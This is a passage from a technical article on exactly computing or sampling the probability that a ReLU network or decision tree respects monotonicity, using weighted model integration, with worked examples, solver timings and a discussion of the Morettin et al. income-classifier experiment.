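The network's first rising piece, from 0 to 0.6, contains 36% of the applicants, the falling piece 28%, and the last rising piece 36%. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) studies this kind of distribution over linear pieces and shows that the probability of a network using a particular piece equals the probability of the corresponding pattern of active and inactive units.

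For pairs, the six combinations have these weights:

| Piece containing x | Piece containing x′ | All ordered pairs | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.0648 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.1008 | 0.0312 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1296 | 0.0371 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.0392 | 0.0392 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1008 | 0.0461 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.0648 | 0 |
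| Total | | 0.5 | 0.1536 |

When both inputs are on the falling piece, every ordered pair violates monotonicity, so the two weights are equal. In the other three combinations with violations, the condition f(x) > f(x′) cuts off a triangle.

In the second row, the violating pairs are those with x + x′ > 1.2, which form a triangle with corners (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.8) and area 0.02. The integral of a polynomial of degree 2, such as the weight 4xx′, over a triangle is exactly the area times the average of the polynomial's values at the midpoints of the three sides. The midpoints here are (0.6, 0.7), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7), where the weight is 1.68, 1.60 and 1.40. The average is 1.56, so the integral is 1.56 × 0.02 = 0.0312.

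Kurscheidt and colleagues use the same idea in higher dimensions. They cut each polytope into simplices, the equivalents of triangles, and apply a rule that is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. A higher degree requires more points, and self-composition doubles the degree of the prior. Still, the degree isn't the main problem, because according to Belle and colleagues, integration remains efficient for polynomials of high degree as long as the number of variables is fixed.

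Dividing the totals gives

0.1536 / 0.5 = 30.72%.

Under this prior, 30.72% of ordered pairs violate monotonicity, so the monotonicity probability is 69.28%, compared with 84% under the uniform prior. With a threshold of k = 0.8, the network passes under the uniform prior but fails under this one.

The four triangles form a diamond centred on x = 0.6 and x′ = 0.8. The weight at its centre is 4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.92, compared with 1 under the uniform prior. Because the diamond is symmetric, 1.92 is also its average weight, so the probability of a violation is 1.92 × 16% = 30.72%. The share of violating pairs roughly doubles because this population has more people with good records, where the dip occurs.

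Morettin and colleagues illustrate self-composition with the unnormalised weight w(x) = x. With this weight, the numerator becomes 0.0384 and the denominator 0.125, so their ratio is still 30.72%.

### Changing the prior without integrating again

If the population changes but the network doesn't, most of the computation can be reused. Kurscheidt and colleagues integrate each term of a polynomial separately and store the results. For a new polynomial with the same terms, they only have to multiply the stored integrals by the new coefficients and add them up. They developed this method for a system in which a neural network chooses new coefficients for every input, but it would also suit a lender whose mix of applicants changes from year to year.

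Suppose the density has the form c₀ + c₁x. The weight of a pair is then c₀² + c₀c₁(x + x′) + c₁²xx′. Over the diamond of violating pairs, the integral of 1 is 0.08, that of x + x′ is 0.112, and that of xx′ is 0.0384. After dividing by 0.5, the share of ordered pairs that violate monotonicity is

2 · (0.08c₀² + 0.112c₀c₁ + 0.0384c₁²).

This is 16% under the uniform density (c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0) and 30.72% when c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 2. If poor records are more common, with density 2 − 2x, the share falls to 5.12%.

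This shortcut works only while the pieces of the prior keep the same boundaries. If the lender retrains a density estimation tree and its thresholds move, the polytopes change and the solver has to start again.

### Testing one feature and dividing zero by zero

With full self-composition, a test of a single feature leads to 0/0, as the previous section noted. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

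f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Let x₁ be a person's wage and x₂ their weekly hours, both rescaled. The score rises with the wage when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and falls with it when the sum is above 1. To test monotonicity in the wage, we need pairs with x₁ < x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′. These pairs form a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional cube. Both integrals are zero because the slice has no four-dimensional volume.

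If we try to avoid this by accepting pairs whose hours, x₂ and x₂′, are almost equal and then shrinking the margin towards zero, the result depends on how we define "almost equal". Under a uniform prior, the share of violating pairs tends to 50% if the margin is the same amount for every pair, and to 71% if it is the same percentage of x₂. A percentage margin is wider for people who work long hours, so it admits more of them, and their scores fall over more of the wage range.

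This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. An event of probability zero doesn't determine a conditional probability by itself. A better solver therefore can't resolve the ratio 0/0, and the engineer has to specify how the pairs arise.

In WMI, the earlier remedy of drawing the other features once means copying only the tested feature. The two copies of the network then have separate wage variables, x₁ and x₁′, but share the hours variable x₂. The integral runs over these three variables, and the condition x₂ = x₂′ is no longer needed.

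With a uniform prior, the ordered pairs fill half of the three-dimensional cube. The violating pairs form two polytopes. In one, both wages are beyond the line where the score starts to fall, and its volume is 1/6. In the other, only the higher wage is beyond the line, but far enough that its score is the lower of the two. This one has a volume of 1/12. Together they make 1/4, so

(1/4) / (1/2) = 50%

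of the ordered pairs violate monotonicity in the wage.

For a network with n inputs, this test integrates over n + 1 variables, whereas full self-composition needs 2n. The income classifier has three features, so the solver integrates over four variables instead of six. With 20 features, it would integrate over 21 instead of 40. This reduction matters because the computation needed to integrate over a polytope depends mainly on the number of dimensions. A joint test of k features, with the others held fixed, integrates over n + k variables.

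The formula still needs two copies of the network, because almost every hidden unit may depend on the wage. Sharing inputs therefore doesn't reduce the number of units, but it does rule out many combinations of active and inactive units, since two inputs that differ in only one feature can lie on only some pairs of the network's pieces.

Morettin and colleagues use a similar partial copy to measure how much noise affects their income classifier. They assume that people exaggerate their years of experience by a random amount. They draw the person and the exaggeration once each and duplicate only the network, using one copy with the true figure and one with the exaggerated figure.

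### When the features are correlated

Even when the two inputs in a pair share all the other features, the engineer still has to choose a distribution for the two values of the tested feature. Here a and a′ denote these values, z the other features, and p the population density. There are at least three reasonable weights.

| Weight of a pair | How the pair arises |
|---|---|
| p(z)·p(a given z)·p(a′ given z) | Draw the other features once, then draw two wages that are typical of such people |
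| p(a, z)·p(a′, z) | Draw two whole people and keep pairs whose other features match |
| p(z)·p(a)·p(a′) | Draw the other features once, then draw two wages from the whole population |

If the tested feature is independent of the others, the top and bottom rows are the same. With a uniform prior on a box, all three rows are the same. Morettin and colleagues use that prior for their single-feature tests, so they don't have to choose among the rows.

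When features are correlated, the weights in the table can give different results. Suppose nobody has both a high wage and long hours, and applicants are spread evenly over the triangle where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The two-input network's score decreases only outside this triangle. With either of the first two weights, both members of each pair lie in the triangle, so no pair violates monotonicity. The weight in the bottom row combines long hours with wages that nobody working those hours earns, and about 14% of ordered pairs violate monotonicity.

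The two weights that gave 0% here can give different results for other networks, because matching whole people underweights small groups, as in the earlier example with self-employed applicants.

I think the top row best measures how often the order is wrong among real applicants. The bottom row better shows how the network would respond if the link between wages and hours weakened, for example after a change in overtime law.

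The top row is harder to compute because it equals p(a, z)·p(a′, z)/p(z), and dividing one polynomial by another usually does not give a polynomial. Even for the evenly filled triangle, the weight is 2/(1 − x₂), which a solver restricted to polynomials cannot integrate exactly. For the same triangle, matching whole people gives a constant weight of 4.

Density estimation trees avoid this problem. Their density is constant on each box, so p(z) is constant on boxes too, and so is the quotient. This is a reason to prefer trees for single-feature tests. Morettin and colleagues point out that, in general, a few pieces of higher degree can be better than a very large number of simpler ones, because the computation needed for integration grows only polynomially with the degree. But this advantage is of little use if the engineer has to approximate the quotient.

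When the tested feature has only a few values, the precondition a < a′ can change the proportions of the groups. This doesn't happen with a continuous feature, because half of the pairs in every group have a < a′. But if the feature is the number of late payments and new customers never have any, no pair of new customers can have a < a′. The probability then excludes new customers and describes only groups in which the number of late payments varies.

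### What fits exactly

The formula can represent ReLU networks exactly, including convolutional ones and those with max or average pooling, because all these operations are piecewise linear. It can also represent decision trees, since their questions are inequalities and each leaf fixes the output. Ensembles can be included if they combine their models' outputs by averaging or majority vote, and the models can be of different kinds, such as a neural network and a tree. The formula can also include ordinary software around the model, such as a rule that compares a credit score with a cut-off.

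A tree has only a few possible outputs, so many pairs of inputs tie. The postcondition should therefore use the weak inequality, as it should for accept-or-refuse decisions.

Weighted model integration can exactly represent priors that are piecewise polynomials, such as density estimation trees. It can also exactly represent sum-product networks, which build a joint density from weighted sums and products of single-feature densities, as long as those densities are polynomial too. Exact solvers can handle polynomials because adding or multiplying them gives another polynomial, and a polynomial can be integrated exactly over any bounded polytope.

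Repeating the calculation on the same network and prior gives the same probability. Morettin and colleagues note that averaging over several training runs would show how stable the training is, but would not make the probability for any one network more precise.

### What needs approximation

Sigmoids inside the network have no exact formula of this kind. The engineer can replace each one with a piecewise linear approximation as close as required, but every extra segment can add polytopes. The result is then exact only for the approximate network.

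A bound on the approximation error makes such a result usable. Suppose the outputs of the two networks never differ by more than 0.01. If the approximate network's outputs for a pair of inputs are more than 0.02 apart, the original network must order the pair the same way. Two WMI calculations with this margin in the postcondition, one for pairs in the right order and one for pairs in the wrong order, therefore give a lower and an upper limit on the original's monotonicity probability.

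Gaussian (normal) priors are the other common difficulty. A Gaussian density is simple to integrate over a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, at least when the features are independent. But the regions of a ReLU network usually have slanted sides, and the integral over such regions generally has no closed form.

Belle and colleagues approximate the standard normal distribution between −3 and 3 with five constant pieces, each equal to the average density over its interval. They also give a smoother version made of cubic pieces, but the formula they print peaks at 0.67, while the standard normal density peaks at 0.40. The cubic pieces match a normal distribution with a variance of one third. Stretching them horizontally by a factor of √3 and dividing their height by √3 gives a peak of 0.385.

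Another option is to keep the Gaussian and approximate the integrals. Spallitta and colleagues point out that enumerating the polytopes doesn't depend on how the solver integrates over them. The solver can therefore find the polytopes exactly, then estimate the weight of each from random points. This allows any density the solver can evaluate and can be faster when integration takes most of the time, but the answer has sampling error.

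Exact integration cannot correct errors in the prior. A density estimation tree trained on 10,000 people only estimates the population's distribution, and another sample of 10,000 from the same population would give a somewhat different tree. A WMI solver might compute a monotonicity probability of 69.28% with one tree and 70.1% with the other, and each result would be exact for that tree's distribution. A lender could check how much the probability varies with the sample by training several trees on different samples and comparing the results.

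## What exact checking has found and what it costs

The exact method has revealed a fault in a trained network that its accuracy did not show. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) computed monotonicity probabilities for the income classifier mentioned earlier, which has three inputs and 16 hidden units. The paper's timings on a network with 96 hidden units, for a narrower property than monotonicity, suggest that the method cannot handle much larger networks.

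### The income experiment

The people in the experiment are artificial, so the true relation between the inputs and the answer is known. Half are women. Weekly hours average 35, with a standard deviation of 5, and years of experience average 20, with a standard deviation of 7. The hourly wage in dollars is

(30,000 + 500 × years of experience) / 1,920,

multiplied by a random factor that varies by about 2%. Yearly income is 48 weeks times the hours times the wage. The network has to predict whether it exceeds $35,000, which is almost exactly what the average person earns.

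The formulas in the appendix are also meant to limit hours to between 10 and 60 a week and experience to between 0 and 55 years, but they swap "minimum" and "maximum", so as printed they would give everyone 60 hours a week and 55 years of experience.

A second version of the data is biased. It raises men's wages by about 10% and lowers women's by the same percentage. (The appendix prints the average change as "01", presumably a misprint for 0.1.)

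Morettin and colleagues trained one network on each version, using 10,000 people and 1,000 passes through the data. Neither network received sex as an input. Each had two hidden layers of 8 ReLU units each and only 113 parameters. Accuracy levelled off at 0.9 after about 300 passes.

As training went on, they computed three kinds of property:

- demographic parity, which compares the share of women the network places above $35,000 with the share of men (a ratio of 1 means equal shares)
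- robustness to exaggeration, the probability that the prediction stays the same when people overstate their experience by up to 15 years, with small overstatements the most likely
- monotonicity in each of the three inputs.

The tests used SA-WMI-PA, an exact WMI solver that Spallitta and colleagues introduced in *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness* (2022). For the first two properties, the prior consisted of two density estimation trees, one for each sex. Every leaf had to contain at least 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the sample, so the two trees had at most ten leaves between them. Trees this small describe the population only coarsely, but they keep the number of polytopes down. The monotonicity tests used a uniform prior.

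### Unbiased data

The network trained on unbiased data violated monotonicity in one input with a probability of about 20%. It is not entirely clear which input, because Morettin and colleagues name the hourly wage in the text, but in the figure caption they give the exception as hours per week and place it in the biased case.

The version in the text is more plausible because it fits the paper's other findings. The network trained on biased data learned every monotone relation, and the unbiased one was more sensitive to exaggerated experience. The paper interprets this sensitivity as a sign that the unbiased network had learned to disregard the wage.

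In the formulas behind the unbiased version of the data, experience almost determines the wage. Among people with 20 years of experience, 95% earn between about $20.00 and $21.70 an hour. A classifier that estimated the wage from experience instead of using the actual figure would be right about 96% of the time, which is better than the trained network. Training therefore does little to correct a wrong slope in the wage. Hours, however, vary independently of the other inputs, and a classifier that didn't use them would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

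The 20% figure could be much lower for pairs of real people, but Morettin and colleagues did not compute monotonicity under the population prior. Under the uniform prior, most pairs include someone whose wage doesn't fit their experience, such as a beginner on the highest wage. The unbiased population contains almost nobody like that, so the network had little training data on how to score them. The uniform prior makes sense if a lender might later use the network on people with different careers.

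The 20% is also a share of ordered pairs, not of people. It includes any pairs with equal outputs, because the printed condition is strict. A network could have such pairs wherever no active units connect the wage to the output, since changing the wage there doesn't change the output.

### Biased data

In the biased data, a man and a woman with the same experience have wages that differ by about a fifth. The network can't infer this difference from experience, and a classifier that ignored the wage would be right less than 80% of the time. The network had to use the wage to reach 90% accuracy. It learned all three monotone relations and was less sensitive to exaggerated experience.

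However, its demographic parity fell sharply as its accuracy rose. The formulas make this almost unavoidable. In the biased data, about 70% of men but just over a quarter of women earn more than $35,000, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a parity ratio below 0.4. The network could produce this disparity without using sex as an input, because the wage already reflected the discrimination.

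Comparing the two networks on accuracy or monotonicity alone would have been misleading. According to Morettin and colleagues, the accuracy curves suggest that the unbiased version was easier to learn, yet the network trained on it had the monotonicity fault. The other network did not have this fault, but its outcomes were less equal.

FairSquare, an earlier tool for verifying fairness, had been applied to networks of similar size. It reports only whether the ratio between the groups exceeds a chosen threshold, and it can't check monotonicity or robustness. WMI computed all three properties with one general-purpose solver.

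### Two sources of cost

The time a WMI solver needs depends on how many polytopes it has to integrate over and how long each integral takes. A method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

Every unit in the network can add polytopes. WMI includes as a special case #SAT, the problem of counting the solutions of a logical formula. #SAT is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists.

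Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Take a formula that joins many short conditions with "or", such as "(a and b) or (b and not c) or …". Making any one condition true satisfies the whole formula. But to count all the solutions, we have to work out how the conditions overlap, and no efficient exact method for this is known. The same difficulty arises when a WMI solver handles violating pairs.

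Integrating over a polytope becomes difficult as the number of variables grows, so the earlier point that integration is efficient holds only when that number is fixed. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) cites a 1988 proof that computing the exact volume of even a single polytope is #P-hard.

Integrating over a polytope by cutting it into simplices can take far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. The standard way to cut an n-dimensional cube produces n! simplices (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for an ordinary cube, 24 in four dimensions, 720 in six and about 3.6 million in ten. Other integration methods don't require n! simplices, but none is efficient for every polytope in high dimensions unless complexity classes that are thought to be different turn out to be the same. Morettin and colleagues used only three inputs in their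 timing experiments to keep integration manageable.

### What the second run adds

Checking monotonicity requires comparing two runs of the network, which increases both computational requirements. We can roughly estimate the effect by counting the largest number of regions the units could create.

Eight planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 93 regions, so the first layer of the income network creates at most 93. The second layer is linear within each of these regions, so it can divide each one into at most 93 smaller regions. One run therefore has at most 93 × 93 = 8,649 regions.

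A monotonicity test in one feature uses four variables and has 16 units in each layer instead of 8. In four dimensions, 16 flat cuts can create 2,517 regions, so two layers can create 2,517 × 2,517, or about 6.3 million. The same calculation works for the larger network from the timing experiments.

| Hidden layers | One run, three variables | Two runs, four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 8 units | 8,649 | 6.3 million |
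| Three layers of 32 units | 170 billion | 310 million billion |

These are upper limits, and trained networks usually have far fewer regions. Requiring one input to be below the other also removes about half of the space of pairs. But the gap between the columns shows that adding a second run can multiply the work by much more than two.

A fourth variable also makes each region harder to integrate over. If the engineer copies all three features instead of one, there are six variables, and a cube has to be cut into 720 simplices instead of 24. The prior adds regions too, because a tree with ten leaves gives a hundred pairs of leaves when both inputs are complete independent draws.

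### Fixing units in advance

In a later version of their paper, Morettin and colleagues built a verifier that uses two techniques to reduce the number of polytopes. The first, bound propagation, comes from ordinary neural network verification. The verifier uses the range of each input to calculate, layer by layer, lower and upper limits for the weighted sum h at every unit. If the lower limit is above zero, the unit is always active and can be replaced by its weighted sum. If the upper limit is zero or less, the unit always outputs zero and can be removed. Either way, the solver has one fewer condition to split on.

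For inputs within 0.05 of 0.7, the example network f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.8) has only one linear piece. The first weighted sum, x − 0.6, lies between 0.05 and 0.15, so that unit is always active. The second, x − 0.8, lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so that unit is always inactive. If the inputs can be up to 0.15 from 0.7, both sums can be positive or negative, and the solver again has to consider all three pieces.

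In deep networks the limits are often wider than the true range, because an upper limit may combine values that cannot occur together. The verifier may then fail to detect that a unit never changes state, which slows verification but doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Stopping early

The second technique, partitioning, is useful when the engineer only needs to know whether the probability of a violation exceeds a limit. The verifier divides the input region into parts, integrates over the violations in each part in turn, and keeps a running total. It can stop as soon as the total exceeds the limit, because the remaining parts can't lower it.

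For the example network under the uniform prior, the ordered pairs cover an area of 0.5, and the violating pairs form four triangles with an area of 0.02 each. If the engineer allows violations in 10% of ordered pairs, the limit is an area of 0.05. Three triangles total 0.06, so the network fails and the solver can skip the fourth. If the engineer allows 20%, the network passes, but the solver has to add up all four triangles to confirm this.

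Partitioning therefore mainly helps find failures faster. The order in which the verifier checks the parts also matters, because dividing the region saves no time if the verifier starts with parts that contain no violations. Morettin and colleagues compared a random order with one based on samples.

### How long it takes

Morettin and colleagues timed the verifier on tests of local robustness, using a network with three inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and about 2,300 parameters. The network classified all the test data of an artificial task correctly. For each of 100 test points, the verifier checked whether the prediction changes with a probability of more than 10% for inputs within a distance ε of the point. They report no timings for monotonicity, either for this network or for the income classifier.

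The experiments tested the network and a random forest, which combines 20 decision trees. The table shows the average time per test point on a 28-core machine, before partitioning was added.

| ε | Network without bound propagation | Network with it | Forest without it | Forest with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.35 s | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.05 | 83.9 s | 10.3 s | 31.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.1 | 275.6 s | 71.4 s | 229.9 s | 1.4 s |

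Bound propagation made the check on the network 23 times faster at ε = 0.01, but only about 4 times faster at ε = 0.1. The speedup should shrink as ε grows, because fewer units stay in one state across a larger region. A monotonicity test normally covers the whole domain, where bound propagation would help least.

The times also varied greatly between test points. For the network at ε = 0.1, the standard deviation with bound propagation was 225 seconds, three times the average, so a few difficult points took up much of the total time.

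They then measured the effect of partitioning at larger distances, with bound propagation switched on. The next table gives the average times for the network by result, with the number of test points in brackets.

| ε | No violations | Violations, but under 10% | Over 10%, no partitioning | Over 10%, random order | Over 10%, order based on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 s (87) | 154 s (5) | 624 s (8) | 394 s | 469 s |
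| 0.15 | 50 s (80) | 749 s (12) | 2,105 s (8) | 1,240 s | 1,000 s |
| 0.2 | 100 s (72) | 1,618 s (16) | 5,067 s (12) | 3,651 s | 2,744 s |

At ε = 0.2, partitioning with the sample-based order cut the average time for points that failed from 84 minutes to 46. For points that passed despite some violations, the time fell only from 27 minutes to 23, and for points without violations it made no real difference. Sampling was worthwhile only on the harder problems, and at ε = 0.1 a random order was faster.

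Without partitioning, the average time over all 100 points was 71 seconds at ε = 0.1 and 939 seconds at ε = 0.2. Doubling ε makes the region around a point eight times as large in three dimensions, while the average time grew by a factor of 13. Partitioning with the sample-based order reduced the average at ε = 0.2 to about 625 seconds.

Forests were much faster to check, probably because a decision tree tests one input at a time and so divides the domain into boxes. At ε = 0.2, the forest's failing points took 135 seconds without partitioning, compared with 5,067 for the network's. For forest points that passed with some violations, the time spent sampling raised the total from 20 seconds to 55.

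### The closest evidence on comparing two models

Morettin and colleagues also checked whether the network and a smaller forest of eight trees gave the same prediction near each test point. This is closer to a monotonicity test because the formula contains two models. At ε = 0.1, checking a point where the models disagreed with probability above 10% took 4,981 seconds on average, about eight times as long as checking a failing point in the robustness test. Partitioning reduced this to 3,031 seconds with the sample-based order and 3,100 with a random one.

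A monotonicity test on this network would be harder because the second model would be another copy of the network instead of a small forest, there would be a fourth variable, and the test would cover the whole domain. It would probably take many hours and might not finish.

By contrast, the yes-or-no checks on the wildfire detector described earlier took at most five minutes each, although that network has about 40 times as many parameters.

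### Fewer polytopes

SA-WMI-PA and its successor, SAE4WMI (structure-aware enumeration for WMI), use the structure of the weight function. SAE4WMI, published in a journal in 2024, produces fewer polytopes than SA-WMI-PA or the older WMI-PA. Spallitta and colleagues give an example in which the weight function has four parts on a rectangle. WMI-PA computes 20 integrals, SA-WMI-PA computes 11 and SAE4WMI computes 8, which is the minimum for this problem because the four parts are not convex.

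In the example, the condition x₂ > 2 affects the weight only where x₁ is greater than 4. SA-WMI-PA still splits the strip between x₁ = 3 and x₁ = 4 at x₂ = 2, so it computes two integrals of the same function where one would be enough, while SAE4WMI avoids this split.

Spallitta and colleagues also tested the solvers on density estimation trees they had trained on public datasets. Each solver computed the probability of randomly generated inequalities between several variables, which resembles the denominator of a monotonicity probability. SAE4WMI needed far fewer integrals than SA-WMI-PA because these datasets contain many true-or-false variables and SAE4WMI leaves the irrelevant ones undecided.

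It also did well against another family of solvers, which first compile the whole problem into a compact circuit and then evaluate it. Compilation works well when few variables interact, but the circuit can become too large to store when many do. Comparing two runs of a network creates many interactions, so enumeration seems to be the better choice for checking monotonicity.

Under a uniform prior, however, the weight function has no structure for SAE4WMI to exploit. The polytopes then come from the network and the ordering conditions, and SAE4WMI loses its main advantage. It should help most when a lender uses a detailed population model with many yes-or-no features.

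### Faster integration

Spallitta and colleagues acknowledge that integration can remain a bottleneck even after SAE4WMI reduces the number of polytopes. In 2025, Kurscheidt and colleagues introduced GASP! (GPU-accelerated simplicial integrator) to address this bottleneck. It cuts polytopes into simplices and evaluates the polynomial on many simplices in parallel on a graphics processor.

GASP! was faster than LattE, an established program for exact integration, on 263 of 270 WMI problems, in some cases by a factor of 10 to 100. Each problem required up to hundreds of integrals, and SAE4WMI found the polytopes for both programs. On a map of a university campus with complicated obstacles, GASP! integrated a polynomial of degree 12 in 17 seconds.

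GASP! doesn't reduce the number of polytopes, and the number of simplices still grows with the number of variables. It may also help less under a uniform prior, because the integrand is then constant and the solver only has to compute the volume of each simplex. Dividing the polytopes into simplices then takes most of the computation, and GASP! uses QHull, an ordinary geometry library, for that step.

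### Letting the polytopes overlap

The polytopes in exact WMI must not overlap. Shaw and colleagues drop this requirement in ttc, a program that estimates the volume of a formula's solutions. In their example, two squares, each with an area of 400, share an area of 100. Describing the combined shape without overlap takes more than two pieces. In one of their test cases, 7 overlapping polytopes replaced 20,595 non-overlapping ones.

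To avoid double counting, ttc keeps a random sample of points. For each new polytope, it removes the sampled points that lie inside the polytope, then adds new ones drawn from the whole polytope. Points in an overlap therefore count only for the last polytope that contains them. The estimated volume is the size of the final sample divided by the sampling rate. With a chosen probability, this estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true volume. ttc solved 1,112 of 1,131 problems, compared with 145 for the best existing tool.

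The gain for monotonicity is likely to be smaller. The two cases of a ReLU unit exclude each other, so the linear pieces of a network don't overlap and there is little to merge. The program also computes only unweighted volumes, which is enough for a uniform prior but not for a population model. In the worst case, the number of polytopes is still exponential.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks Using Branch and Bound* (Boetius et al., 2025) instead narrows bounds on the probability. This cut solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026) deals with enumeration for formulas with only true-or-false variables. Its ideas might speed up the logical part of a WMI solver, but they do not cover linear inequalities or integrals.

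### Publication, code and funding

Morettin and colleagues presented an early version of the framework at a workshop in Warsaw in 2023. In May 2026, Morettin's project page, *Probabilistic formal verification of AI/ML systems*, still listed the fuller paper as a preprint. The page listed SAE4WMI as the solver.

The work is part of Morettin's EU-funded fellowship, PFV-4-PTAI (Probabilistic Formal Verification for Provably Trustworthy AI). According to *Advancing AI safety and efficiency*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one aim is to make the framework easy to combine with existing tools for probabilistic verification. The fellowship also supported Morettin's part in GASP!, which contributed to faster integration.

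The preprint is inconsistent about whether the verifier's code is available. According to a footnote, the code will be released once a journal or conference accepts the paper, but the conclusion describes the solver and benchmarks as already released. The code for SA-WMI-PA, SAE4WMI and GASP! is public, so other researchers could use it to measure how long exact monotonicity tests take.

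## Estimating or bounding the probability without exact integration

One can estimate a network's monotonicity probability by running it on random ordered pairs of inputs and counting how many pairs have outputs in the wrong order. The number of pairs needed does not depend on the network's size, whereas exact weighted model integration took over an hour for some local checks on a network with 96 hidden units. Sampling is therefore the strongest alternative to weighted model integration.

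### Counting violations

Let p be the true share of ordered pairs that violate monotonicity, and p̂ the share among m independent random pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

To get within 0.01 of p with 95% confidence, we need m ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), which is 18,445 pairs. This number is the same for a network with 113 parameters as for one with a billion, although each run of the larger network takes longer.

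Increasing the precision takes many more pairs than increasing the confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% at an error of 0.01 takes 72,544 pairs, about four times as many. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.84 million, a hundred times as many.

If the violation rate is 0.1% or more, the probability of drawing m pairs without a violation is at most 0.999ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 2,995. So if 2,995 pairs show no violation, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a developer could abuse this test by repeating it until the network passes. A network with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% passes about one time in twenty, so 14 attempts with fresh pairs give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. A regulator can prevent this by drawing the pairs itself.

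These numbers also apply only to a single question chosen in advance. An engineer who tests ten features separately and wants 95% confidence in all ten results together needs 29,958 pairs per feature. Varying the tolerance τ, the largest drop that doesn't count as a violation, requires no extra pairs. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the same 18,445 pairs estimate the violation rate to within 0.01 for every τ at once, with 95% confidence, so the engineer can choose the tolerance after seeing the results.

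When violations are rare, other inequalities give tighter limits than Hoeffding's. Ducoffe's guarantee for the shifted braking-distance predictions, mentioned earlier, uses Bernstein's inequality. None of the 181,000 calibration inputs produced an under-estimate, so the guarantee limits the rate of under-estimates to 0.04%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Hoeffding's inequality would have given a limit of 0.76%.

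### Drawing the pairs

The obvious way to obtain ordered pairs is to draw two inputs independently and keep the pair only if the first is below the second in every feature. With n independent continuous features, this keeps a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the pairs. For 20 features, that is about one pair in a million, so collecting 18,445 ordered pairs would require drawing about 19 billion.

If the features are independent, the engineer can avoid this waste by drawing two values for each feature and putting the smaller in x and the larger in x′. This gives exactly the right distribution, because the two draws for each feature are equally likely to come in either order, whatever the values of the other features.

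Sorting goes wrong when features are correlated. Suppose again that nobody has both a high wage and long hours, and that the two draws are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Sorting each feature gives (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), but nobody has the second combination of values.

A density estimation tree avoids the problem because the features are independent within each leaf. For any two leaves, the probability that a draw from one is below a draw from the other is a product of one factor per feature. The engineer can choose a pair of leaves in proportion to its weight times this probability, then draw the values one feature at a time, rejecting only those in the wrong order. With ten leaves, there are only a hundred pairs to consider.

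Testing one feature is easier still, because the two inputs share the other features and the engineer only has to sort two values of the tested feature. This works for correlated features and in any number of dimensions.

### How sampling compares with exact counting

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying regulated AI systems by sampling. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, which correspond to the threshold k and the prior. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The test needs only the system's outputs, so it works on a commercial model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Weighted model integration can't be used on such a model because its formula contains every weight.

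A cited comparison tested RoMA, a statistical tool, against an exact method on collision-avoidance networks of 300 units. Both were used to find the probability that a small random change to the input alters the network's decision. RoMA came within 1% of the exact results in under 16 minutes. The exact method took hours, and on slightly larger problems it had not finished after 24 hours.

RoMA fits a normal distribution to the network's scores and estimates the failure probability from its tail, whereas simply counting failures doesn't require the scores to be normal. For monotonicity, the normal fit could be badly wrong. For example, if f(x) = x and the prior is uniform, the difference f(x′) − f(x) over ordered pairs has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A normal distribution with these values puts 8% of its probability below zero, although the function never violates monotonicity.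 RoMA tests whether the scores look normal before using the fit, and with enough data that test should reject this case.

There is therefore little reason to integrate exactly when checking whether the monotonicity probability is at least 80%. A fraction of a second of sampling would have revealed the violation rate of about 20% that Morettin and colleagues found in their income classifier.

### What exact methods still offer

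An SMT solver can prove that a network is monotone, and so can an exact calculation under the conditions given earlier, but no finite sample can. This limitation of sampling matters most when an attacker is looking for violations. Levy and Perl restrict their certificate to failures that arise by chance, which excludes deliberate attacks.

Exact methods also find violations that are too rare to find by sampling. For the network that decreases only between 0.7000 and 0.7001, one ordered pair in 25 million violates monotonicity, so sampling needs about 75 million pairs for a 95% chance of finding a violation. A small network can process that many in minutes. But if a network with 20 features violates monotonicity only when each feature lies in a particular tenth of its range, that region fills 10⁻²⁰ of the input box, and uniform sampling will almost certainly never reach it.

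Finally, an exact method returns the regions where the violations lie, whereas sampling returns scattered pairs from which an engineer can only guess the boundaries of those regions.

Checking the slope at random points sometimes takes fewer samples than comparing random pairs. The dip between 0.7000 and 0.7001 covers one ten-thousandth of the domain, so checking the sign of the slope at about 30,000 random points has a 95% chance of finding it. Random pairs would take 2,500 times as many samples for the same chance. The central question in monotonicity testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, is which points to compare.

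### Testing the distance to monotonicity

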